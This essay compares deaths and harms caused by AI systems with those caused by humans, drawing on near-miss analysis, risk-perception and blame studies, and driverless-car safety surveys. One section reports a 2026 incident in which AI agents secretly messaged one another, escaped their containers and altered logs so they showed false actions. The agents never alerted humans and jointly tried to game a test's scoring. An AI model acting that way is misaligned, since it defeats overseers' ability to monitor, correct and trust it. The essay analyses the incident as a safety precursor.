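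A near miss can reveal a danger before it causes harm. In late 1974, a United crew misunderstood their approach instructions and narrowly missed a mountain near Washington. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. Six weeks later, in December, a TWA crew misunderstood the same instructions and flew into the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Two years after the crash, the United States introduced a confidential system for reporting near misses, which NASA runs.

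In both cases, the small event predicted the large one because the same mechanism produced them, and the large one happened when one more safeguard failed. A simple count of minor accidents is much less useful, because severe accidents often have different causes from minor ones. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, claimed that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Many managers concluded that preventing minor accidents would prevent a proportionate number of major ones. The safety specialist Fred Manuele and others have disputed both the ratio and the conclusion, and Heinrich's original records have not survived.

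The rate of personal injuries at BP's refinery in Texas City was falling before an explosion there killed 15 workers in 2005. An independent panel later found that BP had wrongly taken its injury rate as a sign that its industrial processes were safe. A drop in accidents such as slips on wet floors was very weak evidence about whether a tower might overflow with fuel.

People who argue from the rising number of AI incidents make the same mistake if they count all kinds of incident together. A few cases in which agents escaped their restrictions might bring the world closer to losing control of an AI system, even if nobody was hurt, while ten thousand more deepfake advertisements wouldn't.

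### What the agent incidents add

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 is a better candidate for a precursor. It adds nothing to the number of deaths caused by AI, and only one entry to a count of incidents, but it shows several safeguards failing in the same event. According to Globaia's summary of the outside investigation:

- OpenAI meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 of them used a shared software store to exchange messages.
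- Agents escaped their containers and altered the machinery that carried out their commands, so a log could show one action while they performed another.
- In roughly 1,300 transcripts, between three and six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.
- Among agents already present when the attack began, participation rose from about a fifth to over 90% within hours.

The last point supports the concern that AI systems can fail together. If each agent had independently had a one in five chance of joining, it would have been practically impossible for over 90% of several hundred to join. The agents influenced one another, and they presumably shared many tendencies from the start.

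Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who read the transcripts, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her opinion deserves weight because she saw evidence that most people haven't. But her figure describes how far the agents had got towards a takeover, not the probability that they would complete one. That probability could be close to zero even if they had got more than halfway.

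For a nuclear plant, analysts can turn a near miss into a probability because they know the remaining safeguards and have data on how often each one fails. Nobody has comparable data for AI agents. The agents in this case were mainly trying to work out how a test was scored, and nothing suggests that they planned to take over anything else. The test was also unusual because it involved tens of thousands of agents, and 30% to 40% of the targets could not be broken into in the way the task specified, which gave the agents a reason to look for another way to score well. The breach shows that such failures can happen, but not how often they would happen in ordinary use.

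Developers could begin to estimate that by recording how many agent runs they carry out and how often each safeguard fails, including when another safeguard prevents any harm. This record might become less reliable as agents improve. Cotra points out that these agents made little effort to hide, and that a later group might hide what it did. Fewer recorded escapes could then mean either that agents were trying to escape less often or that they had become better at hiding their attempts.

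## Whether equal numbers of deaths are equally serious

Suppose the data were perfect and showed that AI systems and humans doing the same job each killed exactly 100 people a year. Many people would still consider the deaths from AI more serious. Some of their reasons look like mistakes, but others don't depend on flaws in the data.

### Voluntary risks and dreaded ones

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr published an influential attempt to work out which risks people accept. He compared the deaths per hour of exposure from activities such as skiing, flying and using electricity with their benefits. He concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them.

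Starr treated behaviour as evidence of which risks people accept. Liu, Wang and Vincent point out in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* that this assumes society has already found about the right balance between risk and benefit. By that reasoning, driverless cars would be acceptable once they were as safe as human drivers, as long as they were at least as useful. But people may put up with a risk, such as that of living beside a busy road, only because they don't know about it or can't avoid it.

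Psychologists therefore began to ask people directly how risky things seemed to them. Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) describes two groups of qualities that make a risk seem worse than its death toll. The first group inspires dread and includes seeming uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic or unfairly shared, while the second includes being new, invisible or poorly understood. In one survey, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts, whose rankings mostly followed expected deaths, put it 20th. Almost 40 years after the first survey of this kind, Americans still ranked the risks in nearly the same order.

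Slovic also argued that an accident can signal further risk. A train crash that kills many people may change little, because people understand trains, whereas a small accident in an unfamiliar system can suggest that worse is coming. A death caused by a driverless car may show how thousands of other cars will behave. This is a good reason to investigate it more thoroughly than an ordinary crash, but it doesn't make the death a greater loss.

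### Comparisons that people resent

*Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons* (Covello, Slovic and Sandman, 1988) is a guide for chemical plant managers on how to explain risks to their neighbours. Its chapter *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons* sorts comparisons into five ranks, from those people are most likely to accept to those they are most likely to resent. The table gives one type from each rank, with an invented AI equivalent.

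| Rank | Type of comparison | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same risk at two times | A driverless fleet's crash rate this year and last year |
| 2 | Alternative solutions to the same problem | Driverless taxis and human drivers on the same streets |
| 3 | One source of a harm and all sources of it | Deaths involving driverless taxis and all road deaths |
| 4 | Risk and benefit | Deaths involving driverless taxis and hours of driving saved |
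| 5 | Unrelated risks | Deaths linked to chatbots and deaths in war |

The manual's classic example of the fifth rank is a manager who tells a public meeting that the plant's emissions are less dangerous than driving there. He seems to be claiming that people who drive have given up their right to object to the emissions. Someone who argues against regulating chatbots by saying that humans kill far more people than AI makes the same mistake. The number of war deaths has no bearing on whether a company should have tested its chatbot more carefully.

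Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990), in *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?*, tested the ranking by asking four groups of people how acceptable they found 14 of the manual's example statements. Their judgements did not correlate with the manual's predictions. In reply, *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?* (Slovic, Kraus and Covello, 1990) concluded that communicators should test their messages. Sandman later conceded that research had not supported all of the manual's "seat-of-the-pants conclusions", but he stood by its warning about the worst comparisons.

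The experiment measured how people react to a comparison, not whether the comparison is sound. Even if everyone at the meeting liked the manager's remark about driving, they would not learn from it whether the plant could cheaply reduce its emissions.

### How much safer people want driverless cars to be

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China. One group rated how acceptable various rates of death and injury would be if humans did the driving, and another did the same for driverless cars. The researchers compared the rates that equal shares of each group accepted and found that people would tolerate driverless cars if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about 100 times lower than the current one.

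When Liu and colleagues put similar questions to 549 people in South Korea, the ratio for deaths averaged 5.5, compared with 4.7 in the 2019 survey in China. For injuries, the ratios were 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China. Waymo's reported 82% reduction in injury crashes would make its cars five to six times as safe as human drivers, enough to meet both countries' standards for injuries. Nobody has yet shown that any driverless fleet meets the standard for deaths.

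The Korean respondents were also unhappy with human drivers. Half would accept at most about 1 death a year per 100,000 people from human driving, when the actual rate was 8.5. Yet South Koreans still drive. People evidently tolerate much more risk than they call acceptable in a questionnaire, so a company that fell short of the fivefold standard might still find plenty of passengers.

Americans showed a similar preference for human drivers in surveys. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies with 4,566 people in total. In the first, only 11% said they would ride in a driverless car that was 10% safer than the average driver. In the third, people on average wanted a driverless car to be safer than 79% of drivers, but a human taxi driver to be safer than only 68%.

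Lower trust may be a bigger reason than dread. In another study, Liu and colleagues asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi ride with either a human driver or a driverless car, each with average safety. The students found the risk of the driverless ride less acceptable, and lower trust explained the difference better than fear did.

*Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) points out that most of this research has studied how dangerous people find driverless cars and neglected how dangerous they find the drivers around them. It cites a 2018 study in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed driverless cars more favourably than regular drivers did. Surveys that mainly reflect drivers' opinions could therefore overstate how much safety pedestrians and cyclists, whom drivers endanger, demand of driverless cars.

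### Who gets the blame

In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), César Hidalgo and colleagues report dozens of experiments in which some participants read about a person's action and others read about a machine doing the same thing. Participants tended to judge people by their intentions and machines by outcomes. In one scenario, a politician or an algorithm responding to a tsunami gambles on saving everyone and fails. Participants judged the politician less harshly, presumably because he meant well. This pattern would make an accidental death seem worse if a machine caused it.

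Most studies of crashes, but not all, find that people blame machines more than humans. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 2021) found in two studies that people blamed both human drivers and driverless cars less in harder situations, but blamed the cars more throughout. In experiments published in 2025, both human participants and language models showed the same bias against machines for identical harm. By contrast, Meier, Wylie and Laham (*Who's to Blame?*) ran three studies with 628 people on driving, medicine and military decisions. In the first two, breaking a rule increased blame about equally for humans and machines.

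When a human and a machine share control, the human can get more of the blame. TU Delft's *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* describes an experiment in which people mostly blamed the supervising driver, even though they recognised that the driver was less able to avoid the crash. Elish described this pattern as a moral crumple zone. In an earlier experiment about a car with one human and one automated driver, participants blamed the machine less when both had made a mistake.

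Blame can even move to the victim. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each read two of four invented cases, such as a fake kidnapping in which criminals cloned a woman's voice from her TikTok videos and her husband paid without checking. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, the user and the system, and 36% gave some of it to the system. The researchers then told them that the law can't hold an AI system at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Blame moved from the system to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the system, depending on the method of calculation.

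Such a shift could be expensive for the victim. Under contributory negligence, the strictest American rule, a victim who is 1% at fault for a $100,000 loss gets nothing. Under pure comparative negligence, the same victim could recover $99,000.

These experiments measure how wrong people think an action was, not how bad its result was. A murder is a worse act than a fatal accident, but the victim dies in both. People can blame a machine more than a human for causing a death and still accept, without contradiction, that the death itself is no worse. All the cases in the experiments, including those given to jurors, were also hypothetical.

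### Reasons that may be biases

Novelty probably makes AI seem more dangerous than it is. As Shariff and colleagues note, about 37,000 people died on American roads in 2018, but none of the other deaths got nearly as much attention as that of Elaine Herzberg, who was hit by a self-driving car. People judge a risk partly by how easily they can think of examples, and one famous crash is easier to remember than thousands of unreported ones. *Risk within Reason* argues that society gives too much weight to risks from frontier technologies and too little to familiar ones such as cars and diet.

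Novelty can still justify caution when it leaves the size of the risk unknown. But that reason does not apply here, because the counts are assumed to be reliable.

People also overrate their own driving. In Shariff and colleagues' second study, the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers, but most drivers can't be in the top quarter. People who believe they are that safe see little benefit in a car that is only slightly safer than average. They would be right if they really were that careful, since a driver with half the average crash rate would take on more risk by switching to a car that was only 30% safer than average.

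Correcting this bias may not help much. In the third study, Shariff and colleagues told half of the participants that people tend to overrate themselves. These participants placed themselves at the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd for the rest. They became less demanding of human taxi drivers but hardly changed the standard they set for driverless cars, so overconfidence doesn't seem to explain the stricter standard for machines.

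People also react badly when something that should protect them harms them instead. Shariff and colleagues describe a study in which participants chose between a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working and one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. Participants preferred the first, although its total risk was about twice as high. The second vaccine didn't shift harm onto someone else, because the same person would receive both the benefit and the risk. If the outcomes are equally bad, this choice looks like a mistake.

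### Consent, fairness and repeated flaws

Lack of consent doesn't by itself distinguish deaths caused by AI systems from deaths caused by humans. A pedestrian hit by a driverless taxi never agreed to share the street with it, but she never agreed to share it with drunk drivers either. Lack of consent matters more when an AI system exposes people to a risk they didn't face before, or removes a way to avoid one. A patient who distrusts one doctor can ask for another, but she can't avoid the software that decides who gets treated first if every hospital in the region uses it.

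A system can also move harm from one group to another while total deaths stay the same. The National Academies' *Understanding Risk* lists fairness and rights among the considerations that officials often leave out when they define a risk problem, and says that these omissions have led to disputes. If a new triage system saves 50 wealthy patients and causes the deaths of 50 poor ones, the total is unchanged, but the poor patients have a strong complaint.

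When nobody is answerable for a death, there is a further wrong, because the family may get neither an explanation nor compensation. Such cases are less common than some philosophers have claimed, and the remedy is more legal than technical. A law that made operators of self-driving cars pay for every death their cars caused would largely address this wrong, even if the cars became no safer.

A single flaw can also repeat across a fleet. If a driverless car misreads a temporary road sign, other cars with the same software will probably misread it too, whereas we learn little about other drivers when one person makes that mistake. The same number of deaths can therefore imply a different future risk, apart from the danger that many copies fail at once.

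Defenders of driverless cars can reply that a company can also correct a flaw across its whole fleet. Nobody can do that for human drivers, some of whom still drive drunk after more than a century, although the danger is well known. The strength of this reply depends on how quickly the company acts. Suppose that a fleet covers 4 million miles a week and a flaw causes one death per 10 million miles. About two people will have died if the company repairs it after five weeks, and about 21 if it takes a year.

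### The cost of waiting

Those who reject a stricter standard for AI systems argue that a death matters as much whoever caused it. The parents of a child killed by a drunk driver have lost as much as the parents of a child killed by a driverless car. If a system would reduce the total number of deaths, people die each year because it is delayed. They are as real as the system's victims, but harder to identify, because nobody can tell which crashes the system would have prevented.

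Even a small improvement in safety can prevent many deaths. Suppose 40,000 people a year die on a country's roads, and self-driving cars that are 10% safer than human drivers could take over a quarter of the driving. They would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, so a regulator who waited five years for a better version would allow about 5,000 deaths that these cars would have prevented.

In 2017 Kalra and her RAND colleague David Groves modelled this choice for the United States. They compared policies that allowed driverless cars on the road once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver, under different assumptions about how quickly people would adopt the cars and how quickly the cars would improve. According to Shariff and colleagues' summary, the most permissive policy would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting for near-perfect cars. The cars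 would start saving lives sooner, and data from their extra miles would help engineers improve them.

That result depends on people using the cars. If only 11% of Americans would ride in a car that is 10% safer, early deployment would save fewer lives and produce less data. Liu and colleagues add that early crashes could provoke an overreaction that puts people off driverless cars for years. Unreasonable public fears could therefore give regulators a sound reason to wait. But that reason rests on a prediction about how people will behave, and it doesn't imply that deaths caused by machines matter more.

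The model also requires regulators to know that the cars are 10% safer. Demonstrating such a small difference in deaths would take billions of miles of driving, so regulators would have to rely on injuries, simulations and other indirect evidence. If the cars were actually 10% more dangerous, the same quarter of the country's driving would cause 1,000 extra deaths a year until someone noticed.

### From 100 deaths to 60

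Suppose that driverless cars replace human drivers in a city, and yearly road deaths fall from 100 to 60. Of the 60 people who die, 40 would also have died with human drivers, but 20 would not have. The driverless cars have therefore saved 60 of the 100 people who would otherwise have died, and killed 20 others.

A *consequentialist*, who judges a policy by its results, would normally approve, because 40 fewer people die (added harm is −40). On a *rights-based* view, some ways of treating people are wrong even when they lead to a better total, so someone who holds this view has to ask whether the city may expose the 20 to a danger that kills them in order to save the 60.

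Much depends on who faced the risk beforehand. If every resident was equally likely to be among the victims, everyone's risk fell from 10 to 6 per 100,000. Even the 20 who died had a good reason to agree to the change before they knew how it would turn out, so many people with a rights-based view would accept it. But suppose that 900,000 residents always travel by car and 100,000 always walk, and that the new cars are bad at detecting pedestrians:

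| | Deaths before | Deaths after | Risk per 100,000 before | Risk per 100,000 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car users | 90 | 30 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Pedestrians | 10 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Everyone | 100 | 60 | 10 | 6 |

The totals are the same, but the pedestrians' risk has tripled so that other people can travel more safely. The pedestrians had no reason to agree to this, and all 20 new victims are pedestrians.

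If slower driving near crossings would bring pedestrian deaths back down to 10 and add 15 deaths among car users, the total would fall from 60 to 55. Both a consequentialist who counts only deaths and someone with a rights-based view would favour it. If protecting the pedestrians would instead add 30 deaths among car users, the total would be 70. The consequentialist would then leave the cars as they are, but someone with a rights-based view might still protect the pedestrians, because no group would then be in more danger than before. To defend that choice, they would have to explain why who bears the risk matters more than preventing ten additional deaths.

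The pedestrians may answer that killing people is worse than failing to save them, but their objection doesn't depend on this distinction. They can say that the city put them in more danger to make other people safer. The distinction is also less clear for a government than for an individual, since the city licenses both kinds of driver and people will die whichever it chooses. *Risk within Reason* argues that society gives too much weight to harm from action compared with harm from inaction.

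### Harms without a death

A comparison of deaths leaves out some of the most serious harms AI systems cause. When a teenager uses an app to turn a classmate's photo into a realistic nude and sends it around the school, nobody dies, but he has violated her sexual privacy and may have made her afraid to go back. She also did not share in any benefit the app brought to others.

Wrongful arrest is another example. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a shoplifter on a store's security video. A fair comparison would include mistakes by human witnesses, which have often helped convict innocent people. But most of the Americans known to have been wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match are Black, so even a system that reduced the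 total number of wrongful arrests could leave one group worse off.

Analysts can put such harms on the same scale as deaths by measuring the time people lose. If each hour Williams spent in custody counted as an hour of life lost, about 12,000 such arrests would equal the death of one person with 40 years left to live. Few people would accept that equivalence, because it leaves out the fact that the police took an innocent man's freedom.
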